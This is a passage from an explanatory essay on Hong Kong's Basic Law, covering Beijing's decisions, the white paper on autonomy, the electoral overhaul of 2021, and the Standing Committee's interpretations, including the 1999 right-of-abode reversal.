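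The least constrained method is a freestanding decision, a ruling by the Congress or the Standing Committee on a particular matter. The Basic Law sets no procedure for such decisions and doesn't list the subjects they may cover. On the mainland they have the same force as laws, according to the Basic Law Bulletin. Some have helped Hong Kong. In 2006, for example, the Standing Committee let the city run a border post under Hong Kong law at Shenzhen Bay, on the mainland, so that travellers could pass both sets of controls in one building.

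On 27 December 2017, the Standing Committee approved a controversial arrangement to apply mainland laws in part of Hong Kong without listing them in Annex III. Hong Kong was about to open a high-speed rail line to the mainland, and the two governments had agreed to put both sets of border controls in its terminus in the middle of Kowloon. Mainland officers would work in part of the station and apply mainland law there, including criminal law. The Standing Committee declared the arrangement consistent with the Basic Law. Its officials argued that Article 18 concerns laws that apply to Hong Kong as a whole, while this arrangement covered one small area and the people who chose to travel through it.

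The Hong Kong Bar Association called the decision the most retrograde step so far in the implementation of the Basic Law. It objected mainly to the reasoning. If national law can apply in part of a railway station because the station is not the whole city, the same argument would allow it to apply in any area smaller than the whole city.

Opponents challenged the checkpoint in court and lost. In a 2021 judgment that the Bulletin quotes, Hong Kong's Court of Appeal also said that a Standing Committee decision of this kind, made in conformity with the constitution and the Basic Law, is binding in the city. The court did not need to settle that point to decide the case, so the remark is not formally a precedent. But a Hong Kong judge still has little room to find that such a decision breaks the Basic Law, because the court also recognised the Standing Committee as the ultimate authority on that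 question.

### Whether autonomy is a right or a delegation

On 10 June 2014 China's cabinet published a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *The Practice of the "One Country, Two Systems" Policy* (2014), which claimed "comprehensive jurisdiction" over Hong Kong. It was the first time since the handover that Beijing had set out in detail its comprehensive authority over the city, according to Yew's *China's White Paper on "One Country, Two Systems"* (2014), a briefing paper from the National University of Singapore. The government held that the city's autonomy "comes solely from the authorization by the central leadership", according to *No 'residual power' for Hong Kong* (2014), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

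Residual power is any power that a constitution leaves unassigned. In the United States it belongs to the states, because they existed first and handed only certain powers to the federal government. The Chinese government holds that Hong Kong never had any power of its own, so anything the Basic Law does not grant stays with Beijing.

The Basic Law largely supports the view that Hong Kong's autonomy is delegated. In Article 2 the National People's Congress "authorizes" Hong Kong to exercise autonomy, and Article 20 allows the city to enjoy further powers that central bodies grant it. Delegation is also common elsewhere. The UK Parliament created Scotland's parliament by statute, and few people consider Scottish self-government a fiction.

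Critics of the white paper had a better argument, which was that the Congress delegated power to Hong Kong through a law, for a stated period, after China had promised to do so in a treaty. Until the Congress amends that law, they argued, Beijing should have only the powers the law gives it, such as appointing the Chief Executive or returning a statute. *China's White Paper on Implementation of One Country Two Systems Policy*, a commentary on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, observes that the white paper instead described the city's autonomy as subject to general central oversight. The practical dispute is whether the Basic Law lists all of Beijing's powers over Hong Kong or only examples of them.

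In the white paper, Beijing also counted judges among the people who administer Hong Kong and must therefore love the country, and hundreds of lawyers marched in silence to protest this later in June. The HKSAR Government welcomed the white paper as a document that "every Hong Kong citizen" should understand fully. A white paper has no legal force, but it showed people in Hong Kong how Beijing would use its legal powers, and Beijing's later decisions followed it closely.

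### What happens in 2047

Nothing in the Basic Law makes it expire on 30 June 2047. The 50-year period appears in Article 5, which protects the capitalist system and way of life. When the period ends, the statute will remain in force until the Congress repeals or amends it, but China's promise to keep things as they are will have ended. The protecting clause in Article 159 will also be weaker, because the "established basic policies" it protects included the 50-year term.

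Chinese leaders have repeatedly said that the system does not need to change. Deng said in 1988 that change would not be allowed in the first fifty years and would not be needed in the second fifty. President Xi Jinping said in Hong Kong on 1 July 2022 that there was "no reason to change such a good system" and that China must keep it for the long term. These are statements of policy, and a later leadership could reverse them without breaking any law.

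Many of the land leases that drove Britain to negotiate around 1980 now run out in 2047. In 2024 Hong Kong passed a law that automatically renews most expiring leases for 50 years. Banks can therefore lend on flats beyond 2047, and officials clearly expect private property to survive. The law does not protect anything else in Article 5, whose "way of life" might include an opposition press. Beijing could preserve the property market without allowing one.

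### The promise of universal suffrage, 1990 to 2015

The Basic Law went further than the treaty on elections by making universal suffrage the "ultimate aim" for both the Chief Executive and the Legislative Council. Article 45 requires a "broadly representative" committee to nominate the candidates for Chief Executive first, but Article 68, on the Legislative Council, has no such condition. Both articles require the method of selection to reflect the "actual situation" in Hong Kong and the principle of "gradual and orderly progress".

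The details of the election rules were in Annexes I and II, which originally had their own amendment rule. It gave Hong Kong the veto it lacks under Article 159. Any change for the years after 2007 needed the support of two-thirds of all legislators and the consent of the Chief Executive. Changes to how the Chief Executive was chosen then needed the Standing Committee's approval. Changes to how the Legislative Council was formed were only reported to the Standing Committee "for the record", as the old text in the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *The Amended Annex I and Annex II to Basic Law* (2021) shows. Democrats took this to mean that Hong Kong could decide for itself how to elect its legislature.

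On 6 April 2004, nine months after the mass march against the security bill, the Standing Committee gave itself the power to decide whether Hong Kong could begin changing its election rules. On its own initiative, it interpreted the phrase "if there is a need to amend" in the Basic Law's annexes to mean that the Chief Executive must first report on whether there was a need, and that the Standing Committee would then decide. Beijing had previously acted only at the last step of the procedure, but there were now five steps, and it acted at the second and the last. On 26 April the Standing Committee ruled out universal suffrage for the 2007 and 2008 elections.

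The legislators still had their veto, and in December 2005 the democrats used it to block a package of modest changes because it contained no date for universal suffrage. In 2007 the Standing Committee announced that Hong Kong could elect its Chief Executive by universal suffrage in 2017 and the whole legislature after that. In 2010 the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, negotiated directly with the Liaison Office and then voted for a compromise that added ten seats to the Legislative Council. Ordinary voters would fill all ten, but only district councillors could stand for five of them. This was the only reform to pass all five steps.

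On 31 August 2014 the Standing Committee set the terms for the 2017 Chief Executive election. Every registered voter could vote, but a nominating committee modelled on the existing Election Committee would choose two or three candidates, each of whom needed the support of more than half its members. Beijing's supporters dominated the Election Committee, so no democrat could expect to be nominated. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days, from late September to mid-December, to demand open nominations, but Beijing did not change the terms.

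The Hong Kong government put the proposal to the Legislative Council on 18 June 2015. It needed 47 of the 70 votes and got eight, with 28 against. Most of the government's supporters had walked out in a failed attempt to delay the vote, but the proposal would have failed even if they had stayed.

People in Hong Kong still disagree about whether the democrats were right to reject the proposal. Supporters said that one person, one vote was within reach, and that even Beijing-approved candidates would have had to compete for about 3.5 million voters. The democrats answered that an election among screened candidates would give Beijing's choice a popular mandate, and that the Standing Committee would then treat the "ultimate aim" as achieved. Both arguments seem reasonable. Events after 2019 make the offer look better than it did at the time, although Beijing could have withdrawn it as easily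 as it withdrew other concessions.

### From the 2019 district elections to the 2021 overhaul

The opposition usually won a little more than half of the popular vote. In 2016 its candidates won 55 per cent of the vote and 19 of the 35 geographical seats, which ordinary voters fill by district, according to *2021 NPC Session* (2021), an analysis by NPC Observer, an independent website that follows China's legislature. The business and professional seats kept the opposition out of power.

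On 24 November 2019, after almost six months of protests, Hong Kong elected its district councils, which advise the government on local matters and have few powers. About 71 per cent of registered voters took part, the highest turnout in any Hong Kong election, and the democrats won 388 of the 452 seats. This meant they could also take all 117 of the district councils' seats on the 1,200-member Election Committee.

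The opposition then planned to win a majority in the Legislative Council. In July 2020 it held unofficial primaries, in which about 600,000 people voted. One of the organisers, the law professor Benny Tai, proposed using the majority to reject the government's budget. Under Articles 50 to 52, the Chief Executive could then dissolve the council once, and would have to resign if the newly elected council rejected the budget again. Tai's supporters saw this as a use of powers that the Basic Law gives legislators, while the central government saw it as a plan to seize control of Hong Kong. Prosecutors later used the 2020 security law to charge 47 people involved in the primaries.

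At the end of July 2020, election officials barred twelve opposition candidates, including four sitting legislators, from the Legislative Council election, and the government postponed the vote for a year because of the pandemic. Article 69 limits a legislative term to four years, so the Standing Committee passed a decision to extend the sitting council's term, which also kept the four barred legislators in office.

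On 11 November 2020 the Standing Committee passed another decision, which strips legislators of their seats if the authorities find that they support independence, seek foreign interference or otherwise endanger national security. The Hong Kong government removed four legislators the same day, without a vote or a court hearing. Article 79 of the Basic Law already listed the ways a member could lose office, and it required a two-thirds vote of the members present for misbehaviour or breach of oath. The other 15 members of the democratic bloc resigned in protest, leaving the council almost without an opposition.

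On 11 March 2021 the National People's Congress voted 2,895 to none, with one abstention, to change the whole electoral system. It told its Standing Committee to rewrite Annexes I and II, and the committee did so unanimously on 30 March. Hong Kong's legislature had no vote on the annexes, but in May it passed the local laws needed to carry them out.

| | Before March 2021 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative Council: geographical seats | 35 | 20 |
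| Legislative Council: business and professional seats | 35, of which ordinary voters filled five | 30 |
| Legislative Council: Election Committee seats | 0 | 40 |
| Legislative Council: total | 70 | 90 |
| Members of the Election Committee | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Election Committee seats for district councillors | 117 | 0 |
| Who must agree to further changes | Standing Committee, two-thirds of legislators, Chief Executive | Standing Committee |

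The last row shows how Hong Kong lost its veto. The old annexes required the consent of two-thirds of legislators for any change, but nothing protected that requirement. The Congress bypassed the annexes' procedure by relying on its general powers under China's constitution to decide what systems apply in a special administrative region. The Standing Committee now needs only to "solicit views" in Hong Kong before it changes the rules again. NPC Observer's *Legislation Analysis* (2021) expected these consultations to be narrow, like the small-scale ones that had just taken place.

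The Election Committee also became easier to control. Organisations replaced individual practitioners as the voters in most of its professional sections, and officials or members of mainland-linked bodies now hold many seats automatically. The number of people and organisations entitled to vote for the committee fell from about 250,000 to about 8,000. Members of government-appointed local committees, such as the District Fight Crime Committees, replaced the elected district councillors.

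The voting method for the 20 remaining geographical seats favours the weaker camp. Each of the ten districts has two seats, every voter chooses one candidate, and the top two win. A camp that unites behind one candidate is certain of a seat with just over a third of the vote, and its opponents need more than two-thirds, split evenly between two candidates, to be sure of winning both. With the vote shares of 2016, each camp would probably have won ten seats.

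### Vetting and the meaning of "patriot"

Candidates for the Legislative Council need 10 to 20 nominations from members of the Election Committee, including at least two from each of its five sectors. The fifth sector consists entirely of Hong Kong members of national bodies, such as deputies to the National People's Congress, who can together block any candidate by refusing to nominate them.

The national security department of the Hong Kong police then reviews the nominee and reports to the Committee for Safeguarding National Security, which the Chief Executive chairs. That committee judges whether the nominee meets the legal requirements to uphold the Basic Law and swear allegiance to Hong Kong as part of China. If it finds that the nominee does not, it sends an opinion to the Candidate Eligibility Review Committee, a small group of senior officials and other people whom the Chief Executive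 appoints. The review committee decides, and courts cannot hear challenges to a decision based on such an opinion.

Beijing justified these changes by the principle of "patriots administering Hong Kong". In documents for the Congress, it argued that the old system had loopholes through which "anti-China, destabilizing elements" had tried to take power. It cited the 2019 protests, the primaries and opposition filibusters. The Basic Law Bulletin adds that some legislators elected in 2016 had refused to take the oath of allegiance. An official quoted in Beijing Review's *National legislature amends Basic Law annexes to improve Hong Kong's electoral system* said that vetting ensures candidates meet requirements already in the law.

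Some of this is fair. Many countries require legislators to swear loyalty to the constitution, and few would tolerate members who used the oath to insult the state. Filibusters had kept one of the council's main committees from choosing a chair for more than six months. Deng had also made patriotism a condition in 1984.

But the 2021 rules go further than Deng did. He wanted patriots to be the "main body", which leaves room for others, while the new rules require every candidate to qualify as a patriot. His definition also let patriots believe in any political system. In February 2021 Xia Baolong, the head of Beijing's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, repeated that definition but added that a patriot must respect "China's basic system". According to NPC Observer, he said this meant the socialist system led by the Communist Party. A Hong Kong politician who campaigned for an end to one-party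 rule on the mainland, as the main opposition parties had done for decades, would presumably fail this test.

Beijing says universal suffrage is still the goal. NPC Observer reports that an official said in March 2021 that Hong Kong could reach it "earlier" now that patriots were in charge. The Basic Law Bulletin describes the overhaul as consistent with "gradual and orderly progress". This is hard to reconcile with the number of seats ordinary voters fill.

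### Elections since 2021

| Legislative Council election | Seats filled by ordinary voters | All seats | Share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20 | 60 | 33% | 53% |
| 2000 | 24 | 60 | 40% | 44% |
| 2004 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 56% |
| 2008 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 45% |
| 2012 | 40 | 70 | 57% | 53% |
| 2016 | 40 | 70 | 57% | 58% |
| 2021 | 20 | 90 | 22% | 30% |
| 2025 | 20 | 90 | 22% | 32% |

The share of Legislative Council seats elected by ordinary voters rose steadily from 1998 to 2012, as the Basic Law had envisaged, but in 2021 it fell below its 1998 level.

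Turnout fell by almost half between 2016 and 2021, probably mainly because opposition supporters had no one to vote for. Of the 90 winners in 2021, only one, the social worker Tik Chi-yuen, described himself as outside the government's camp. Carrie Lam, then Chief Executive, had suggested before the election that a low turnout could mean that people were satisfied with the government. The pandemic may explain a little of the drop, but Hong Kong had few infections in December 2021 and the government made public transport free on polling day. The government had also made it a crime to publicly urge people to boycott the vote or spoil their ballots.

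The election of 7 December 2025 took place eleven days after a fire in a housing estate killed more than 150 people. Turnout was slightly higher than in 2021 because the register had shrunk, but slightly fewer people voted. In 2023 the government cut the number of district council seats that ordinary voters fill from 452 to 88 out of 470, and turnout fell from 71 per cent to about 28 per cent.

Members of the vetted legislature can still oppose particular measures, and they rejected the government's bill on same-sex partnerships. But they cannot campaign to replace the government. In 2022 the Election Committee elected John Lee Chief Executive, with 1,416 votes for and eight against.

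In its latest account of these years, *Hong Kong Safeguarding China's National Security* (February 2026), the Chinese government says that security has upheld and improved "one country, two systems" and serves the city's residents.

The opposition parties remained legal but had little left to do. The Civic Party, a party of lawyers and other professionals, voted to disband in 2023. That year several Democratic Party members tried to stand for the district councils but could not get the required nominations from government-appointed committees. The League of Social Democrats dissolved in June 2025, citing intense political pressure. Senior Democratic Party members told reporters that Chinese officials or intermediaries had warned them to close their party too. Its members voted to dissolve it on 14 December 2025, a week after an election in which it had no candidates.

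## Who decides what the Basic Law means

Article 158 gives Beijing final authority over what the Basic Law means, as Article 159 does over amendments to it. The Standing Committee can adopt an interpretation that Hong Kong's highest court has rejected, and the city's courts must then apply it.

### The text of Article 158

The article has four paragraphs:

1. The power to interpret the Basic Law belongs to the Standing Committee.
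2. The Standing Committee authorises Hong Kong's courts to interpret "on their own", when they decide cases, the provisions that fall within the city's autonomy.
3. The courts may interpret the other provisions too. But if a judgment depends on a provision about the central government's responsibilities, or about its relationship with Hong Kong, the Court of Final Appeal must ask the Standing Committee to interpret that provision before the case ends. The courts must follow the answer, though judgments they have already given stand.
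4. The Standing Committee must consult its Committee for the Basic Law, half of whose twelve members come from Hong Kong, before it interprets anything.

The first paragraph of Article 158 lets the Standing Committee interpret the Basic Law without a court case or a request, even on the subjects that the second paragraph leaves to the courts. Many Hong Kong lawyers nevertheless assumed that Beijing would leave those subjects alone and would interpret other provisions only when the court asked.

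Critics raised this problem during the drafting of the Basic Law. Tam Yiu-chung, a pro-Beijing politician who helped write it, recalled in the South China Morning Post's *Unpacking Hong Kong's laws, 25 years after handover* that they had asked how the courts' power of final adjudication could be genuine if the Standing Committee had the final say on the text.

Final adjudication is the power to decide a case conclusively, and final interpretation is the power to settle what the law means. Suppose a city bans vehicles from a park and fines a woman for cycling there. The highest court rules that a bicycle is not a vehicle and cancels the fine. If the court has only final adjudication, the city council may be able to declare the next day that "vehicle" has always included bicycles. The woman's fine would stay cancelled, but every other cyclist would have to pay.

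Hong Kong's courts have the power of final adjudication, as China promised in the Joint Declaration. The treaty does not mention interpretation, so Beijing did not contradict its wording by keeping that power for itself.

### The right-of-abode cases of 1999

Many Hong Kong residents had children on the mainland. Under colonial law, a child born outside the city to a permanent resident had no right to live in Hong Kong. Article 24 of the Basic Law changed this on the day of the handover. Its list of permanent residents includes "persons of Chinese nationality born outside Hong Kong" to Chinese citizens who are permanent residents.

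Children who had overstayed as tourists or come illegally began to report to the immigration authorities and ask for identity cards. When about 5,000 had done so, the legislature passed an emergency amendment on 10 July 1997, according to the Hong Kong law professor Johannes Chan in *Hong Kong's Constitutional Journey*. Anyone claiming the right now needed a certificate, which they could apply for only from outside Hong Kong. They also first needed permission to leave the mainland from the authorities there, who rationed it by quota. The legislature backdated the rule to 1 July, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Ng Ka Ling & Others and Director of Immigration*, so it applied to children already in the city.

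Two of the children, Ng Ka Ling and Ng Tan Tan, sued through their father. They argued that the amendment took away a right the Basic Law gave them and that the legislature that passed it was unlawful. China had replaced the elected council with a provisional one after quarrelling with Britain over late colonial election reforms. A 400-member committee chose the provisional council, which the Basic Law did not mention.

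The government relied on Article 22, which requires people from other parts of China to get approval to enter Hong Kong. It said this requirement applied to the children too.

On 29 January 1999, five judges of the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal ruled unanimously in *Ng Ka Ling And Another v The Director Of Immigration* (1999) that permanent residents did not need the mainland's permission to come and live in the city. In a companion judgment for 81 applicants, *Chan Kam Nga v Director Of Immigration* (1999), the same judges decided that a child qualified as a permanent resident even if neither parent had been one when the child was born.

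The court did not ask the Standing Committee to interpret Article 22, which plainly concerns relations between Hong Kong and the mainland. It reasoned that Article 24 was the "predominant" provision in the case and lay within the city's autonomy, so it had no duty to refer anything. Albert Chen, another Hong Kong law professor, objected that the court should first have asked which provisions it needed to interpret. Chan sees force in this, but replies that Chen's approach would require a court to refer a case whenever a provision on relations with Beijing had some marginal relevance. Chen seems to have the better argument on the wording of Article 158. The children would have lost if Article 22 had applied to them, so its meaning affected the judgment.

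### The claim to review Beijing's acts, and the "clarification"

The Court of Final Appeal also claimed the power to examine acts of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee and to declare them invalid if they contravened the Basic Law. It reasoned that the Basic Law was a national law and bound the central authorities as well. According to I-CONnect's *Two kinds of unconstitutional constitutional interpretations*, Hong Kong's Court of Appeal had earlier taken the opposite view, comparing the Congress to the British Parliament, whose acts a colonial court could not strike down.

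The court then used this power to uphold what Beijing had done, finding that a preparatory committee acting under powers from the Congress had lawfully set up the provisional legislature. *In the Shadow of Sovereignty* (2025), a study of Chinese influence on Hong Kong's law, compares the claim to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court asserted its power to strike down federal laws. In that case, too, the judges claimed a large power while giving the government the result it wanted. But China's own Supreme People's Court has no such power, and Beijing did not intend to let a regional court have it.

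Mainland legal scholars, whom people in Hong Kong took to be speaking for the central government, condemned the ruling. On 24 February the director of immigration asked the court to clarify the passage on the Congress. The Hong Kong Bar Association asked to intervene, arguing that a court cannot reopen a judgment it has delivered, but the court refused its request.

The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal heard the application on 26 February and answered the same day. The judges called this an "exceptional course" in a short statement issued under the same case name. They accepted that their power to interpret the Basic Law came from the Standing Committee's authorisation, and that they could not question the authority of the Congress or the Standing Committee "to do any act which is in accordance with" the Basic Law.

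If the last few words of the statement still let the court ask whether an act is in accordance with the Basic Law, the court gave up nothing. Chan writes that the statement "had the virtue of not clarifying anything". It let both sides claim to be satisfied, and the court never again suggested that it might strike down an act of the Congress.

### The estimate and the reversal

The children still had the right to live in Hong Kong. That spring, the Hong Kong government published an estimate that the two rulings would give 1.675 million more people on the mainland the right to move to the city. About 690,000 would qualify at once, and the rest, their children, would qualify only after the parents had lived in Hong Kong for seven years. The city then had fewer than seven million people. Elsie Leung, the justice secretary at the time, later told the South China Morning Post that hospitals, schools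 and housing could not have coped with a 25 per cent rise in ten years.

The estimate probably overstated how many people would have moved. It counted everyone who would have had the right, including some who would surely have stayed where they were, and it relied partly on survey answers about children born outside marriage. But even half that number would have been a great many people, and the public largely sided with the government.

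Chief Executive Tung Chee-hwa asked for help from the State Council, which then asked the Standing Committee to interpret the Basic Law. Article 158 does not give the Chief Executive a role in seeking interpretations, but it does not forbid such a request. On 26 June 1999 the Standing Committee ruled that mainland-born children did need permission to leave the mainland, and that at least one parent must already have been a permanent resident when the child was born. It also said that the court should have referred the question to it, and that its interpretation reflected the law's original intent, as described by a Chinese committee in 1996, six years after the National People's Congress passed the law.

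An opinion written six years later is weak evidence of what legislators meant. The reading itself was defensible, however. "Born … of those residents" can mean that the parents were residents at the time, and the Court of Appeal had ruled against the 81 applicants before the highest court ruled for them. The legal profession objected less to the reading than to how the government obtained it, by getting a different answer from another body after losing in the highest court.

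The children who had won in January kept their right, as Article 158 requires, but the Standing Committee's interpretation now applied to others. On 3 December 1999 the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal ruled in *Lau Kong Yung v The Director of Immigration* (1999) on 17 people who had claimed residence after the January rulings and faced removal. The court accepted that the Standing Committee's power was general and unqualified, so the committee could interpret any provision without a request from the court. The court also held that the interpretation stated what the law had been since 1 July 1997.

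Thousands of others argued that officials had led them to expect the same treatment as the January winners. The court rejected most of their claims in January 2002, in a group of cases that the Hong Kong Judiciary's *Ng Siu Tung & others v. The Director of Immigration* summarizes.

### A case Beijing let pass

In 2001 the Court of Final Appeal had to decide whether a child born in Hong Kong to mainland parents had the right of abode. The Standing Committee's 1999 interpretation had endorsed in passing a 1996 opinion, which implied that such a child did not. The judges held that Article 24 clearly covers Chinese citizens born in Hong Kong, and that outside documents could not change a clear meaning. They treated the endorsement as not binding.

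The Standing Committee said publicly that it disagreed but did nothing more, and the Hong Kong government did not ask it to. Leung explained that a second reversal within two years would have seriously damaged the court's authority. Officials also thought that little was at stake, because only a few hundred mainland women a year came to the city to give birth. The number rose sharply over the next decade, and the government eventually stopped most of them through administrative measures.

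Beijing had the legal power to overrule the court on exactly the same article and chose not to use it.

### The interpretations since 1999

By late 2025 the Standing Committee had interpreted the Basic Law five times and the 2020 security law once.

| Date | Subject | Who asked | Was a case pending? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 1999 | Right of abode | Chief Executive, through the State Council | No, the highest court had ruled | Children born on the mainland needed an exit permit and a parent who was already a permanent resident at their birth |
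| 6 April 2004 | Election rules | Nobody | No | Reform could not begin without Beijing's consent |
| Late April 2005 | Chief Executive's term | Acting Chief Executive, through the State Council | Yes | A successor serves only the rest of the term |
| 26 August 2011 | Immunity of foreign states | Court of Final Appeal | Yes | Hong Kong must follow China's rule |
| 7 November 2016 | Legislators' oaths | Accounts differ | Yes | An insincere oath costs a member the seat, with no second attempt |
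| 30 December 2022 | Foreign lawyers in security cases | Chief Executive, with the State Council's approval | Yes, the trial had yet to begin | The Chief Executive or a security committee decides, and the courts cannot review the committee's decision |

Chief Executive Tung Chee-hwa resigned in March 2005, just over halfway through his second term. Article 46 sets the Chief Executive's term at five years, and Hong Kong officials thought his successor would serve a full term until they consulted officials in Beijing. On 4 April someone asked the Hong Kong courts to settle the question. Donald Tsang, the acting Chief Executive, asked Beijing instead, and later that month the Standing Committee decided that the next Chief Executive would serve only until 2007.

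The government's reason was that the city had to choose a new leader by 10 July and the courts might not finish in time. Chan calls the issue a fairly simple question of interpretation that Hong Kong's own legal system could have handled. The deadline was real, but no one gave the courts the chance to hear the case quickly, as they can with urgent cases.

Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal has asked the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to interpret the Basic Law only once, in 2011. FG Hemisphere, an American investment fund, held two arbitration awards against the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A Chinese state-owned company owed Congo fees under a mining agreement, and the fund asked Hong Kong's courts to have the money paid to it instead. Under the common law, a foreign state can claim immunity for acts of government but not for commercial dealings. China's foreign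 ministry told the courts that China gave foreign states immunity for both.

The Court of Final Appeal split three to two. The majority thought that a region could not have a different rule on foreign states' immunity from the country it belongs to. It ruled provisionally for Congo and referred four questions to Beijing. The two dissenters held that this was an ordinary common-law matter and that Congo had given up its immunity by agreeing to arbitration, so the court had nothing to refer. The Standing Committee confirmed the majority's view.

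The outcome is hard to call an intrusion, because most federal countries also want a single policy on foreign states. China has since moved towards the common-law position. Under a law in force since January 2024, foreign states can be sued in its courts over commercial activities.

In October 2016 two newly elected legislators who favoured independence, Sixtus Leung and Yau Wai-ching, inserted insults to China into their oaths. The Legislative Council's president was prepared to let them retake the oaths, and the Hong Kong government went to court to stop him. The judge had heard the case but not yet decided it when the Standing Committee interpreted Article 104, which requires legislators to swear allegiance. The *South China Morning Post* reports that the Standing Committee acted on its own initiative, while *In the Shadow of Sovereignty* describes a request from the city's government.

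Under the interpretation, anyone who takes the oath in a manner that is "not sincere or solemn", or deliberately changes the words, loses the office immediately. The judge removed both legislators a week later and said he would have done so without Beijing's interpretation. The interpretation mattered more for four other opposition members, whose oaths the council had already accepted. One of them had paused for several seconds after each word. Because an interpretation states what the law has always been, the court was able to apply it to their earlier oaths and unseated all four in July 2017.

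Five of the six held geographical seats, so the opposition fell from 19 of those 35 seats to 14, while the government's supporters held 16. The opposition lost the majority it needed to block other members' proposals, and in December 2017 the government's supporters changed the council's rules to make filibusters harder.

The security law has its own clause on interpretation, which gives the power to the Standing Committee and does not mention the courts. Jimmy Lai wanted the British barrister Tim Owen to defend him. Hong Kong's courts allowed it, and on 28 November 2022 the Court of Final Appeal refused to hear the government's appeal. John Lee, the Chief Executive, announced the same day that he would ask Beijing to interpret the law.

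The Standing Committee decided that before admitting a foreign lawyer, a court must obtain a certificate from the Chief Executive on whether the lawyer's involvement raises a national security issue. It did not ban foreign lawyers outright. If the court has no certificate, the Chief Executive's Committee for Safeguarding National Security decides. The Chief Executive's government was prosecuting the case. Owen did not appear at the trial.

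The city's government made its 2022 request, like the one in 1999, just after losing in Hong Kong's highest court. In 2005 and 2016 the Standing Committee acted before a Hong Kong judge had ruled. Only one of the six interpretations came through the referral procedure in Article 158, which Hong Kong's lawyers had expected to be the normal route.

### Why the court could build strong case law

Between these interventions, Hong Kong's judges made a great deal of constitutional law. They held that the police must take reasonable steps to help lawful assemblies go ahead peacefully. They struck down a rule that made new immigrants wait seven years for social security, and ruled that a transsexual woman could marry a man.

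The Basic Law forbids Hong Kong's legislature to pass laws that contravene it, but does not clearly authorise judges to strike such laws down. Several of its drafters had argued that the courts should have no such power, and one called the idea "strange". But the Court of Final Appeal asserted the power in its *Ng Ka Ling* judgment, and the Standing Committee's reversal did not overturn that part of the judgment.

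In *The Politics of Constitutional Common Law in Hong Kong under Chinese Sovereignty*, Eric Ip (2016) uses "political transaction costs" to explain how a court with no police or budget of its own managed this under an authoritarian sovereign. These are the effort of reaching a decision, giving orders and making sure that people obey. On his account, a divided government that faces a public ready to protest finds it hard to punish a court.

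Hong Kong was politically divided. Ip reports that between 1997 and 2012 the government passed only about 56 per cent of its planned legislation, and defiant legislators shelved or suspended most of the rest. They also blocked the election reforms of 2005 and 2015. In 2012 two candidates from Beijing's camp fought a bitter contest for Chief Executive. Large protests stopped the security bill in 2003 and a compulsory "national education" course in 2012.

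The court was also useful to the government. When it found the rules on covert surveillance unconstitutional in 2006, it suspended its ruling for six months so that the police would keep their powers while the legislature passed new rules. It usually deferred to the government on public spending. Officials could tolerate such a court, and its approval made their other decisions look more legitimate.

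The Court of Final Appeal also rarely referred questions to Beijing. In 2013, in a case about whether foreign domestic workers could gain permanent residence, the government asked the court to have the Standing Committee clarify its 1999 interpretation. The judges declined because they could decide the case without a referral, and they ruled in the government's favour. They also added a requirement that any argument for a referral must at least be plausible.

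Ip treats 1999 as an exception that supports his account. The public, the Hong Kong government and Beijing briefly sided against the court that year, and it lost.

His explanation works better for the Hong Kong government than for Beijing. The Standing Committee needs no votes in the Legislative Council, so division there did not make an interpretation harder to pass. Beijing was more likely restrained by fear of damaging Hong Kong's reputation for the rule of law, which fits Leung's account of why the authorities held back in 2001.

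In work published in June 2016, Ip was cautiously optimistic about the court as long as the city's divisions lasted, and he thought they were unlikely to fade. He also warned the court to stay away from disputes over electoral reform. The interpretation on oaths came five months later, in a case that the judges could not avoid because the government had brought it.

By 2021 the deterrents had weakened because the legislature had almost no opposition and mass protest had stopped. Judges had already begun to concede more. In 2018 a High Court judge upheld the mainland checkpoint in the city's rail terminus, largely adopting the views of the government's expert witness, a Peking University professor, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top legislative body has binding power over Hong Kong*. He declined to say whether Standing Committee decisions bind Hong Kong in general. In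 2021 the Court of Appeal said that they do. *In the Shadow of Sovereignty* cites several scholars who find that the courts now defer more to the government and to Beijing.

Ip's forecast was wrong, but events support his explanation, because the court weakened when the condition he named disappeared. A partial exception also fits his explanation. In 2023 the Court of Final Appeal gave the government two years to create a legal framework for same-sex couples, and in 2025 the vetted legislature rejected the resulting bill. The governing camp is still divided on social questions, and the court can still rule against the government on them without a response from Beijing.

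### Ordinary Chinese law, or a way around the text

The Chinese and Hong Kong governments regard this as normal. Writing as Hong Kong's justice secretary in *Celebrating the 30th Anniversary of the Promulgation of the Basic Law*, Cheng (2020) points out that the Chinese constitution gives the Standing Committee the power to interpret all national laws, including the Basic Law. On this view, the Standing Committee let the city's courts interpret the Basic Law without giving up its own power to do so.

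Chan explains that the arrangement also had a practical purpose. When China rebuilt its legal system after the Cultural Revolution, it had judges of very uneven training across a huge country, and a single interpreter kept the law consistent. Jiang Shigong of Peking University goes further in *Textualism, structuralism and originalism* (2008), defending the first three interpretations as skilful uses of methods that lawyers everywhere would recognise, such as reading an article in the light of the whole law.

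Defenders also say Beijing has shown restraint. Albert Chen, who sat on the Committee for the Basic Law, told the South China Morning Post that Beijing had acted rarely and, in the words of a former chairman of that committee, only when "forced". Five interpretations of the Basic Law in 28 years is indeed not many. Hong Kong's courts did not have the last word under the British either, because Parliament in London could override them by statute.

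Critics answer that a parliament which overrides a court normally does so openly, by passing a new law for the future. The Standing Committee instead announces what the old law has always meant, without hearing the parties. Chan observes that an interpretation can amount to an amendment made without the amendment procedure. Article 159 bars amendments that contravene China's basic policies for Hong Kong, but Article 158, which governs interpretation, contains no such limit. The 2016 rule that a legislator gets no second attempt at the oath appears nowhere in Article 104, so an ordinary reader would call it an addition.

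Cheng is right about Chinese law, but her argument does not rebut the critics' main point, that a promise protects people poorly when the side that made it can decide afterwards what it promised. In practice, the Basic Law bound Hong Kong's own government, which lost many cases under it and usually complied, but bound Beijing only as long as Beijing was content with the courts' reading.

The power to interpret the Basic Law also influenced the courts when Beijing did not use it. Ip notes that after 1999 the judges paid much closer attention to the political consequences of their rulings, and no one can know how many cases they would have decided differently without that experience. The Standing Committee has never interpreted the articles on speech, assembly or the press. It left the courts' generous reading of those articles in place, and in 2020 it made a security law that the courts had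 to apply alongside that reading.

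## Who controls the police, the army and security law

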